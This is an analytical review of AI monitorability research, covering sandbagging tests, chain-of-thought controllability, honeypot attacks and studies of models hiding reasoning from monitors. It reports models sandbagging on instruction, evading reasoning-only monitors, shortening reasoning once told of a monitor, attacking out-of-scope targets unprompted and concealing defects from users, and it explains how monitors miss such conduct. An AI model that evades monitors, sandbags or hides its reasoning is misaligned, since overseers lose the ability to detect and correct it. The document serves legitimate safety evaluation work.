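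OpenAI took three samples per question or task in its sandbagging tests and used Wilson confidence intervals. The ordinary Wilson calculation treats every sample as independent, but a model that reveals its sandbagging in one sample will probably do so again on the same question. If the correlation between samples of one question is 0.5, then 1,200 answers to 400 questions carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data, can account for this correlation by redrawing whole questions with all their samples.

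The bootstrap is unreliable when a test contains very few violations. If a monitor misses all three violations in a test, every redrawn sample also shows zero recall, and the error bar has no width. The Wilson interval for zero out of three runs from 0% to 56%. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its GPT-5.6 system card, which reported results with as few as two positive cases. For Astra, it raised the minimum to three in outcome-property tests, but even when a monitor catches all three, its true recall could be as low as 44%.

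When a model behaves better, there are fewer positive cases for measuring a monitor's performance. In Background Work, OpenAI tests whether a model promises to continue working after the conversation when it has no means of doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol made such promises much less often than its predecessor, leaving only two to five positive cases per data point, and those were unusually hard to spot. Its monitorability score fell. A developer looking only at the score might have mistaken better behaviour for a serious loss of oversight. Red teams get more positive cases by telling the model to do the side task.

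Recall also depends on the labels that separate violations from innocent runs. Suppose there are 40 real violations and the monitor catches 36, so its recall is 90%. If the grader wrongly labels 10 innocent runs as violations and the monitor correctly doesn't flag them, measured recall drops to 72%. OpenAI read the missed cases from Astra's longer reasoning on Confirmation Consent and found that most were disagreements of this sort between monitor and grader. In some, Astra relied on approval the user gave later, which the reasoning-only monitor couldn't see.

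Grading errors can also make a monitor look better than it is. If the grader and the monitor are similar language models, they may miss the same violations, which are then left out of the recall calculation. Checking the outcome directly is safer where the task allows it. OpenAI does this in its sabotage test by inspecting the state of the reconstructed services to see whether the side task succeeded.

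For some runs, the problem is what the label measures. On Impossible Coding Tasks, the monitor flagged Sol's reasoning in runs that were labeled innocent but in which the model had cheated and later removed the cheat. The grader was right about the final code, but a developer might well want to know about the removed cheats. Before testing, the red team and the developer need to agree whether a violation means a plan, an attempt or a completed act.

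### What a stronger monitor can change

OpenAI's 2025 tests used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitored model and varied the monitor. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, as did reasoning monitors allowed to think longer. In a separate comparison, extra thinking by the monitor helped more when it could read o4-mini's chain of thought than when it saw only o4-mini's actions and answers.

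Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, explain where a better monitor can gain. In their analysis, a reasoning monitor has to predict what the model will do from its reasoning, then judge whether that conduct has the property in question. Errors in the prediction are the *information gap*, and errors in the judgement are the *elicitation error*. Both are measures of how far the monitor's probabilities are from the true ones, and together they limit how much accuracy the monitor loses compared with an ideal one:

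loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

For current models, Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to dominate, for instance when a misleading justification distracts the monitor. More capability, more thinking time or better instructions could reduce it. A badly prompted monitor may fail on evidence it could have understood, so the test result also depends on how well the monitor is elicited.

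Reading the reasoning can improve even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*) over reading the prompt alone, where *I* is the information, in natural units, that the reasoning adds about the misconduct. If *I* is 0.02, the improvement can't exceed 20 percentage points. If guilty and innocent runs both have empty reasoning, *I* is zero and a stronger reasoning-only monitor gains nothing. If guilty runs have empty reasoning more often, a monitor can use that as evidence, but it will also flag innocent runs in which the model had little to say.

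More reasoning by the monitor isn't always worth the extra compute. On one model in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reasoning before scoring used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and improved AUC by only 0.013 to 0.036. AUC measures how well scores rank violations above innocent cases across all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Reasoning's Razor* found that detectors often became nearly certain of their false positives as they reasoned. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because a monitor can improve its g-mean² and still do poorly when a developer tolerates very few false alarms.

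Changing the monitor also makes scores harder to compare over time. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to monitor GPT-5.6 Sol in Sol's system card, then used Sol as the monitor in Astra's. A difference between the scores in the two cards could therefore come from the model, the monitor or both. OpenAI avoided this problem by testing Sol again with the new monitor, but Sol was then reading its own reasoning. In Anwar and colleagues' analysis, a monitor identical to the model it watches has no information gap, so the retest may have favoured Sol over Astra. The advantage is probably small, given how much of the difference disappeared at equal lengths. OpenAI could check by scoring both models with a monitor from another family.

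## How far can models control their written reasoning when simply asked?

Testers can study the effect of an instruction alone, without asking the model to do a side task, misbehave or hide anything. They give it a harmless instruction about the form or content of its chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase, and measure how often it obeys. This rate is the model's *CoT controllability*.

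In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) use an instruction about capital letters as a stand-in for concealment. They explain that current models seem to have no reason of their own to evade a monitor. If testers give a model a reason, it may still fail because it is unreliable or because it honestly reports what it is doing, and neither failure shows that it couldn't hide its reasoning. An instruction about capital letters avoids these problems, but the skill it measures may not be the one needed for concealment.

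### The CoT-Control suite

OpenAI announced their test suite, CoT-Control, in March 2026 in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. It has over 13,000 tasks (14,076 in Chen and colleagues' summary), each of which pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. The problems come from three sets of exam questions (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam), from BFCL, which tests the use of software tools, and from SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of software. The instructions are of three kinds:

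- *Suppression*: leave something out, for instance by reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".
- *Addition*: put something in, such as a given word in every sentence.
- *Style*: change how the text looks, for instance by using only lowercase letters.

A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply. OpenAI tested 13 models, and the scores of current frontier models ran from 0.1% to 15.4%. But one of the researchers said in the discussion under the summary that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored high, and guessed that its developer, Anthropic, had put training pressure on its chain of thought.

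Models scored low despite understanding the instructions. They often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it. They also did far better when the same kind of instruction applied to the final output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 61.9% of the time in its output, against 2.7% in its reasoning. The paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the reasoning figure as 5%. Its abstract ties that figure to instructions like the "chromosome" one, so it may cover a different selection of tasks, or the researchers may have revised the test. The gap is large with either figure. An earlier benchmark, *ReasonIF* (2025), also found that many leading models appeared to follow instructions in their answers but often failed to in their reasoning.

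Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised compliance by up to 4 percentage points. Automated prompt optimisation also raised compliance, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

Chen and colleagues are cautiously reassured by these results. In the discussion, one commenter objected that SHADE-Arena, where models attempt a side task while monitored, is closer to the real threat, and that Claude models were improving quickly on it, from 0.8% for Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6% for Opus 4.6. One of the researchers agreed that such a test would be useful, but argued that the CoT-Control tasks are very simple, so a model that can't keep a single word out of its reasoning is unlikely to manage the more complex control that a covert side task requires. Another commenter worried that a model might learn to reason its way to a respectable excuse, which tests of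 word choice or capitalization wouldn't measure. The researcher expected this to be even harder for models, but noted that someone could test it.

### The rise by September 2026

OpenAI ran CoT-Control again for the GPT-6 Astra system card, this time comparing chains of thought of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. These figures cover only the three sets of exam questions, but OpenAI found that results on them closely tracked results on the full suite. Astra complied more often than the other two models in each question set and for all eight types of instruction. OpenAI also observed that Astra could write very long chains of thought that satisfied complex constraints.

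The March range isn't directly comparable with the three September figures because it doesn't hold length fixed. The September figures are comparable with each other, and they show a very large change between successive models. In March, OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time, but six months later that conclusion didn't fit its newest model.

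OpenAI doesn't know why controllability rose in Astra, though it is quite confident that changes in architecture aren't the reason. Controllability increased over the course of Astra's RL training, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment with a small open model, RL cut it by more than a factor of ten. METR (2026) found that a little fine-tuning can also raise it. The most suggestive clue is that the rise coincided with an improvement in Astra's ability to do tasks without any written reasoning. Chen and colleagues had already found that models control their reasoning less well when they need it to reach the right answer. A model that can find the answer internally can write its reasoning however the user asks, and this may explain much of the rise in Astra. The two correlations fit that explanation but don't establish it.

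Astra may not be the most controllable model. Cheng (2026) claims in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody noticed because it came out before CoT-Control existed. A forum post is weak evidence for a ranking, but if Cheng is right, the 15.4% maximum in March was only the maximum among the models OpenAI chose to test, and at least one developer's model was already well above it. The passage Cheng quotes from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September, is about what happens when developers train on the chain of thought, and doesn't give a controllability score.

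### Why UK AISI's figures are higher

The system card reports that in UK AISI's own controllability test, Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% | 44.8 points |
| UK AISI | 48% | 93% | 45 points |

Astra showed far more control than Sol in both tests, but the scores differed between the tests by about 32 points for each model. The similar gap suggests that AISI's test was easier, rather than that it picked up something peculiar to Astra. This explanation is an inference, because the card doesn't specify which constraints AISI used, how strictly it graded them or how long the reasoning was.

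The length of the reasoning could account for the whole difference. AISI and OpenAI both found that control falls considerably as reasoning gets longer. A model that obeyed in 95% of its short chains of thought and 61% of its medium-length ones would score about 92% overall on a test where nine questions in ten need only short reasoning and the rest need medium-length reasoning.

The choice of constraint can matter just as much. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 82% when told to reason in capitals and 0% when told to avoid a particular word. Two testers who picked different instructions could therefore correctly report very different scores for that model.

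AISI made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability, because it ran only non-agentic monitorability tests and did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors.

### Length and size

Part of the effect of length is probably arithmetic. If a model gets each sentence right 99% of the time, independently, it gets through 10 sentences without a mistake in 90% of attempts, 50 in 61%, and 200 in only 13%, even though its control over each sentence stays the same. The effect still matters, because a monitor may also need only one incriminating sentence. But a modest improvement per sentence can raise the score a lot. At 99.8% per sentence, the model would get through 200 sentences in 67% of attempts.

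Comparing models at equal length, as OpenAI did, removes most of this distortion. But Astra tends to write less than Sol, so its 1,000-token chains of thought may come from harder questions. Models have less control over their reasoning on harder questions, so the 60.9% figure may understate Astra's advantage.

Model size has a weaker effect. In two families of open-weight models, the larger models had somewhat more control than the smaller ones, but the gains shrank among the largest. Size and recency don't predict control well across different product lines. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5, perhaps because it had learned to adjust how long it thinks, while newer Claude models scored lower than older ones. Chen and colleagues only guess at the reasons for both results.

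### Is a low score an inability?

A model that scores near zero might lack control over its reasoning, or it might have control that an instruction alone doesn't bring out. Van Deventer and colleagues found a good deal of this unused control in open models and traced it to the first word.

Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B began almost every chain of thought with "Okay". Without any instruction, both models gave that word a probability of over 99.5%. Telling them to write in capitals or number each sentence made a compliant opening more likely, so the models had registered the instruction, but the total probability of all compliant openings stayed below 0.25%. Once a model had begun in its usual way, it tended to continue like that.

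The researchers then supplied the first token and scored only what the model wrote after it. Compared with the instruction alone, this raised Qwen3-32B's score for numbering its sentences from 0% to 79%, and its score for reasoning in Spanish from 4% to 88%. In another experiment, they prevented the models from opening with "Okay" or "Alright" but let them choose another word. Average compliance over eight instructions rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 2.9% to 22.5% for OLMo.

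This weakens the argument that a model which fails such simple tasks must also fail at concealment. A model may fail to write in capitals only because its habitual first word isn't in capitals. That habit wouldn't stop it from leaving a plan out of its reasoning or adding a false justification halfway through, because neither requires an unusual first word. For these models, a low CoT-Control score may reflect how they start their reasoning more than their ability to hide things from a monitor.

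Some reassurance remains. Supplying the first token didn't help Qwen3-32B avoid a forbidden word. Its success rate went from 25% to 23%, and supplying 64 tokens raised it only to 32%. OLMo stayed at about 5%. Of all the instructions tested, leaving something out looks most like hiding it, and the difficulty here seems to be real. The experiments covered only open-weight models, so they don't show whether OpenAI's models have the same opening habit.

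### Does control predict monitorability?

The case for CoT-Control as an early warning rests on the assumption that models with more control over their reasoning are harder to monitor. The first CoT-Control results did not test this. Van Deventer and colleagues looked for the link in twelve models from several developers. They measured the models' compliance with eight instructions, then ran six evaluations from OpenAI's monitorability suite with a monitor that could read the reasoning but not the final answer.

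Controlling written reasoning turned out to involve separate abilities. Some models were good at changing how their reasoning looked but very bad at leaving things out, and others were the reverse.

| Model | Capitals | Spanish | Avoid a word | Avoid first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75% | 96% | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 74% | 0% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 23% | 47% | 57% | 81% |
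| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 8% | 13% | 33% | 61% |

Qwen3.6 averages 44% across these four instructions and Gemma 29%, although Gemma is much better at the part that resembles concealment. Scoring explains some of the contrast, because a text that is three-quarters capitals scores 75%, while a text with one forbidden word scores zero.

The researchers used Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the same models, to relate control to monitorability. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no consistent relation. If control made models harder to monitor, the values should be negative.

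The correlations between control and monitorability were negative only for some instructions on some tests. On physics questions where the monitor had to identify the theorems a model used, the correlation was −0.55 for avoiding a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person, but it was positive for all six addition and style instructions, ranging from 0.29 to 0.74. Science questions with a planted hint showed the same split more weakly. On Scruples, the test about agreeing with a user's moral judgement, every kind of control correlated with higher monitorability. Two other evaluations, on sandbagging and on remembered facts about the user, showed mostly weak correlations.

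None of these numbers is strong evidence. With twelve models, a single correlation has to be beyond roughly ±0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so even the −0.55 falls short. The study has 48 correlations, and two or three would be expected to pass that threshold by chance. Several evaluations also barely separate the models. The physics scores all lie between 0.87 and 0.96, and the Scruples scores between 0 and 0.22. Van Deventer and colleagues call their correlations descriptive and note that they didn't test deliberate evasion.

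Reasoning length might also produce the negative values, even if the models have no skill at concealment. A model that writes more has more chances to use a forbidden word and gives the monitor more to read, so it would score low on suppression and high on monitorability. A terse model would show the opposite pattern.

The same difficulty affects the most striking comparison, between Astra and Sol. Astra has far more control than Sol and is harder to monitor, as the early-warning theory predicts. But under ordinary conditions, it was harder to monitor mainly because it wrote less, which nobody had told it to do. A greater ability to work without written steps could have given Astra more control and also made it harder to monitor. In that case, control would be a symptom of the problem and not its cause, though it could still be useful to track.

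Better evidence would come from changing how well one model can control its reasoning and measuring the effect on its monitorability. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) did this with a small open model trained for greater control, and the worrying result is the one in its title. For comparisons between existing models, Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting suppression separately from addition and style, and checking each against a model's ability to withhold what a monitor needs. Until someone has done that, a sharp rise like Astra's is a good reason to run tests with a real monitor, but a low score doesn't justify skipping them. OpenAI itself warned in March that low controllability can't guarantee high monitorability, because reasoning can become uninformative without any deliberate control.

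## What changes when the model knows of the monitor or is told to avoid it?

The GPT-6 Astra system card describes two experiments in which OpenAI kept the forbidden task the same and changed only what the model knew about its monitor or whether it was told to evade the monitor. The task was to attack computer infrastructure in one experiment and to underperform on purpose in the other. Knowing about the monitor made detection much worse in the infrastructure experiment but hardly affected it in the underperformance experiment. Explicitly telling the model to evade the monitor made detection worse in both.

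### The honeypot test

ExploitGym is an academic benchmark in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI took some of the benchmark's hardest problems and added a honeypot, a second flag planted in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases without any suggestion to do so. Astra never did, so OpenAI had to tell it to attack for this test.

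OpenAI compared three conditions at four levels of reasoning effort, counting only attacks that succeeded:

- With no mention of a monitor, a CoT-only monitor had 100% recall.
- When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning and couldn't see its actions, recall was substantially lower, even though the message didn't ask the model to hide anything.
- When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor, recall fell further.

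A full-context monitor still caught every successful attack. OpenAI attributes this to how incriminating the actions were, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch misconduct that looks like ordinary work.

Astra wrote less reasoning once it knew about the monitor, and in some successful attacks it wrote none, even at the highest effort settings, where a model would normally write the most. OpenAI concludes that Astra has a propensity to evade when it knows someone is monitoring it. That may be right, but the message about the monitor also drew attention to the reasoning text, and a model with good control over that text might shorten it whenever it is mentioned. OpenAI could check by adding the same message to ExploitGym problems without ordering an attack. If the reasoning shrank just as much, the message would be shortening reasoning in general, not only reasoning about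 misconduct. The monitor would still have less to read, but the original result would be weaker evidence about Astra's inclinations.

Not all recent models show this effect. OpenAI later ran the test on GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, and found neither a propensity nor an ability to evade the monitor. OpenAI thinks this is probably because GPT-6 Sol has less control over its reasoning. Its CoT-Control score at matched length was 23.2%, compared with Astra's 60.9%. Two models aren't enough to establish that link, but it is consistent with other evidence described below.

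### The sandbagging tests

In the second experiment, OpenAI told models to sandbag on 400 WMDP questions and on 50 tasks from Monorepo-Bench, an internal software-engineering benchmark in which the model implements requested code changes. OpenAI sampled three attempts at each question or task.

On WMDP, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI counted a question as sandbagged if the model answered it correctly in the control condition and incorrectly after the instruction. This label is imperfect because a model sometimes gets a question right once and wrong the next time without intending to fail. These unintended errors probably had little effect on the results, since a CoT-only monitor looking specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's cases.

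Adding a sentence that told Astra its reasoning was monitored barely changed the monitor's recall, and OpenAI saw no covert concealment. But when Astra was explicitly instructed to evade detection, the same kind of monitor caught less than 11% of its sandbagging on WMDP, while recall for Sol remained near 100%.

On Monorepo-Bench, the specialised monitor's recall for Astra fell to zero when Astra was told to evade it. Sol has no recall figure because it didn't sandbag on this benchmark even when told to, so there were no violations for a monitor to catch. Sol may have been unwilling or unable to sandbag.

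OpenAI also tried the first layer of its production monitoring system, which reads the full record with the sandbagging instruction removed. This layer is supposed to catch more than the next layer but raise more false alarms. It still missed almost all the sandbagging on WMDP, for both models in every condition. On Monorepo-Bench, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging even when Astra had not been told to hide it, and 2.1% when it had.

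| Test of Astra | Monitor | Effect of knowing about the monitor | Recall after an instruction to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CoT-only | Substantial fall from 100% | Lower still |
| Honeypot | Full-context | None (100%) | 100% |
| WMDP | Specialised CoT-only | Little or none | Below 11% |
| Monorepo-Bench | Specialised CoT-only | Little or none | 0% |
| WMDP | Production, first layer | None visible (close to 0%) | Close to 0% |
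| Monorepo-Bench | Production, first layer | Below 50% with or without it | 2.1% |

A rate that rounds to 2.1% requires at least 47 cases. If OpenAI scored both monitors on the same runs, the specialised monitor's zero also comes from at least 47 runs, and the upper end of its 95% Wilson interval is no higher than about 8%. The true rate could be slightly above zero, but the result doesn't rest on only a few runs.

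The production monitor's WMDP result shows why testers need the condition without any concealment. In that condition, the monitor already missed nearly all of the sandbagging, so its recall barely changed when Astra was instructed to evade. Without that baseline, testers could mistake the small change for robustness. OpenAI concludes that the monitor would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

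### Why did awareness matter in only one of them?

The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, so any explanation is conjecture. But Astra hid nearly all of its sandbagging when OpenAI told it to, so it apparently could have hidden it when given only the sentence about monitoring, but didn't.

The messages may explain the difference. The honeypot message revealed a blind spot, and the attack consists largely of commands, so Astra could keep working in that blind spot. The WMDP sentence revealed only that the reasoning was monitored, and a multiple-choice question gave Astra nowhere to work except in its reasoning.

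Astra may also have taken the longer message as a hint. The developer had ordered an attack and then listed everything the monitor would miss. An employee told both things might well conclude that the employer wanted discretion. If Astra interpreted the message that way, the "awareness" condition was partly an implicit instruction to hide, and recall fell more because Astra was following instructions than because it was evading oversight on its own initiative. The short WMDP sentence implies such an instruction much less strongly.

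The difference may instead come from the tasks. An attack on infrastructure is more obviously misconduct than a wrong answer, so a model that has learned to associate monitoring with punishment might react more strongly when the task is an attack.

Swapping the messages would help separate these explanations. OpenAI could give the short sentence to the model in the honeypot test and a detailed account of the monitor's scope to the model answering WMDP questions. If the larger effect then appeared on the WMDP questions, the content of the detailed message would be responsible, but if it still appeared in the honeypot test, the task would be responsible.

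### Awareness in other models

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether a notice about monitoring would make models more candid and found almost no average effect. Mehta gave 11 models multiple-choice questions containing hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models mentioned the hints 20.7% of the time without the notice and 21.8% with it. With about 1,900 trials in each condition, the average effect was probably between a fall of 1.4 percentage points and a rise of 3.8.

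This is weak evidence about concealment. Nothing in the task gave the models a reason to hide the hint, and the notice also asked them to make their reasoning accurate, which could have cancelled out any tendency to say less. Mehta classifies only four of the 11 models as reasoning models. The count also relied on matching words and phrases, including ordinary ones such as "notice", so some mentions may have had nothing to do with the hint.

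Awareness of the monitor appears to matter more when agents have a covert task. Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* that agents who knew about the monitor were substantially harder to catch.

Models can also learn about monitors in training rather than from a prompt. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels studied this by training eight models on invented documents. In the main experiment, each model first learned to conceal known product defects from users. The researchers then trained one version of it on more documents about that behaviour and another on documents about a CoT monitor. The monitor documents explained that the monitor flagged signs of the behaviour and that detection led to shutdown. Neither version was trained on examples of reasoning.

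Undetected deception was more common in the monitor-aware version of all eight models. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of the cases in which there was a defect to conceal. Haskins and colleagues' breakdown of all the responses from this model, with and without a defect, makes it possible to calculate recall:

| gpt-oss-120b | Not taught about the monitor | Taught about the monitor |
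|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and detected | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Deceptive and undetected | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| All deception | 46.4% | 37.7% |
| Recall | 96% | 32% |

The monitor-aware version deceived users somewhat less often, but the monitor caught only a third of its deception. Writing less can't fully explain this, because the version deceived users in 16.6% of responses with reasoning turned off, while its undetected deception alone came to 25.7% with reasoning on. The reasoning seems to have helped it deceive while giving the monitor little evidence.

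The drop in detection was larger in models with more control over their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.80. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.96. Still, this result tests controllability as a warning sign more directly than Van Deventer and colleagues' comparison, because it measures how much detection dropped once a model knew about the monitor. It also fits OpenAI's explanation for the difference between Astra and GPT-6 Sol.

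It is less clear that the models were hiding their reasoning *from the monitor*. A reader of the study pointed out that the training documents included a rule that models should not reveal internal information about defects to outsiders. If a model treats its reasoning as something outsiders read, it might apply the same rule there, with no separate aim of deceiving an overseer. Haskins and colleagues don't rule out that the models simply learned to avoid a concept. They also stress that information about monitoring was far more concentrated in their documents than it would be in ordinary training data.

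Ordinary training data does contain some of that information. A commentary called *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that text about AI companies reading their models' reasoning may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, a cause it says OpenAI doesn't consider. The honeypot result is evidence against the idea that such text lowers monitorability by itself, because the CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack until OpenAI mentioned monitoring to Astra. Astra might still use what it learned in training to decide what to do once a prompt mentions a monitor.

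### An instruction to hide can give the model away

An instruction to hide should make the model harder to monitor, but the model may also repeat that incriminating instruction in its reasoning. To measure how much this matters, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models tasks such as choosing a flight or rating a job applicant. They added an irrelevant detail to each task that pushed the model towards a particular answer. In the explicit version, they told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In the implicit version, they only mentioned the detail in passing.

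With the explicit instruction, a monitor detected 60% to 94% of the cases in which the detail had changed the model's behaviour. With the passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the fourth. The monitor had an advantage in these tests because it knew exactly which detail to look for.

Developers could lower detection by accident. In the everyday choices, Duzan and Cooper Stickland tried system prompts of the kind a developer might write to keep a model focused on relevant facts. Detection of the implicit influence fell from 16% to as low as 5%, but the influence remained. Lowering detection in the explicit version took a deliberately adversarial system prompt. That prompt combined awareness of the monitor with further pressure to conceal, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of awareness.

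These detection rates don't carry over to sabotage, because an irrelevant detail that biases an answer is not a plan to deceive. But the comparison does show that adding an explicit instruction doesn't always make a test harder for the monitor. The instruction gives the model a reason to hide, but the model then has to hide the instruction too. Sol was detected almost every time on WMDP, which suggests that it couldn't keep the instruction out of its reasoning, while Astra mostly could. If models continue to gain control over their reasoning, instructed tests will probably become harder for monitors. When a model still repeats its instructions, a high detection rate may largely reflect how well the monitor spots the instruction, which a model acting on its own motives would never have received.

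### Knowing the scope is not knowing the prompt

Telling a model what its monitor can see reveals less than showing it the monitor's prompt. The honeypot message disclosed the monitor's scope, but not what it was looking for, how it weighed the evidence or when it would raise a flag. The WMDP sentence disclosed even less. The documents in the study by Haskins and colleagues went a little further by naming the behaviour that the monitor flagged. However, they did so through training and together with a threat of shutdown.

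None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing the model the monitor's prompt, and neither do those of Mehta or of Duzan and Cooper Stickland. Isolating it would require two groups of runs that differ only in whether the model receives that prompt.

The sandbagging tests would be a poor choice for trying this with Astra. The specialised monitor's recall was already below 11% on one benchmark and zero on the other, so disclosure could hardly lower it further. Testers would need a task on which the monitor still catches a good share of violations after the model is told to evade it. The task also shouldn't be one where the model's actions reveal the violations, as they did to the full-context monitor in the honeypot test, because knowing the prompt would then be unlikely to help the model.

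### Orders and inclinations

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that its findings about evasion are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which OpenAI instructs the model to evade monitoring. The caveat clearly applies to the sandbagging results. Astra was told to underperform and hide it, so those results measure its ability to sandbag covertly, not its propensity to do so.

The evidence only partly covers the second honeypot condition. OpenAI told Astra to attack but not to evade the monitor, and the monitor's recall still fell. Unless Astra took the message as a hint to evade, this is the only result here that bears on what the model is inclined to do. But Astra was following orders when it attacked. A model that chose to attack might have a stronger reason to hide, or might not think of the monitor at all.

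Astra sometimes misbehaves without being told to, at least in simulation. UK AISI gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake, and OpenAI published the results in the same system card. Astra carried out malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much that influenced its actions. These runs didn't measure evasion, so they don't show whether a model that attacks unprompted would also shorten its reasoning if it learned that someone was reading it.

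## How much do guidance, feedback and automated search add?

Step-by-step guidance helped GPT-6 Astra most against monitors that read only its reasoning, and hardly at all against specialised monitors that saw the full record. There is less evidence on feedback and automated search, and most of it comes from tests without a reasoning monitor. It does show that repeated attempts can help a lot and that testers can easily misjudge the result.

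### Guidance on the side task

In the guided versions of OAI-repo Sabotage v2 and Sneaky Sandbox Escape, OpenAI gave the model steps for completing the side task but no advice on concealment. Any difference in detection between the guided and unguided versions is therefore a side effect of help with the side task.

Astra evaded CoT-only monitors in the sabotage test substantially more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, particularly with guidance and at lower reasoning effort. In the sandbox test, Astra could evade the CoT-only monitor even without guidance, but mostly at low effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave it more chances to mention the side task by accident.

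Short reasoning probably explains much of this, but not all of it. Among the guided sabotage runs in which Astra completed the side task and evaded the CoT-only monitor, the average chain of thought grew longer as the reasoning budget rose. So Astra could sometimes write more without being caught. Guidance may also have raised the evasion rate by helping Astra finish more side tasks, if OpenAI calculated that rate as a share of all attempts.

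Monitors that could see Astra's actions were much better at detecting the sabotage. Against a specialised monitor with the full record, successful evasion was close to zero in the sabotage test, and OpenAI saw none in the sandbox test. Even with guidance, the model has to issue commands that this monitor can see. OpenAI did publish one guided run in which the sabotage succeeded and this monitor didn't flag it.

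A developer shouldn't expect its production monitor to do as well. OpenAI built the specialised monitor for high recall, with little concern for false alarms, to find out whether a reasonable monitor could detect the sabotage. Its production system gives each suspected problem a priority and pages the security team only for the highest one, which Astra had some success at avoiding. Runs that avoided it may still get a less urgent flag, but a slow response to sabotage could be almost as bad as none.

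OpenAI also tested whether more time helps. It repeated the sabotage test for its *dots*, which are always-on agents powered by Astra, with a simulated time budget of 30 minutes. Evasion rates were similar to Astra's without the extended budget, in both the guided and unguided versions.

These comparisons don't measure how much advice on concealment would add. The full-context results seem most likely to change with it, because instructions for completing a side task don't make the necessary commands look innocent.

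### A search that transferred poorly

When OpenAI used automated prompt optimisation on CoT-Control, the gains transferred poorly to new types of instruction, such as writing without spaces between words. A small amount of fine-tuning seems to generalise better. With 240 training examples, none of them from CoT-Control, METR raised average compliance on the suite from 2.9% to 8.8% across four models.

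Poor transfer is reassuring only against some adversaries. A model that starts to misbehave during ordinary work has no optimiser to write it a new prompt for each situation. An attacker with a copy of the monitor can run a new search for every task, so poor transfer just means the attacker needs more compute. The experiment also predates Astra and had no misconduct for a monitor to catch, so it is weak evidence of how far the same search would lower a monitor's recall.

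### What repeated attempts add

If an attempt succeeds undetected with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If a prompt has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even though the prompt hasn't improved. Tests that allow one attempt and tests that allow 50 can therefore give very different results for the same monitor and red team.

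The 64% figure holds only if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Suppose instead that 2% of attempts succeed undetected, the monitor catches 10%, and the other 88% fail without attracting attention. If the developer shuts the attacker out after the first catch, the chance of success within 50 attempts falls to about 17%. This is one reason for testers to record whether failed attempts raise a flag.

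The result also depends on how the chance of success varies between tasks. In this invented example, the average is 2% per attempt in every row:

| Chance of undetected success per attempt | Tasks beaten after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every task | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 20% on one task in ten, none on the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% on one task in fifty, none on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

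Testers can't tell these cases apart from a single attempt per task. They have to repeat each task and keep the results separate.

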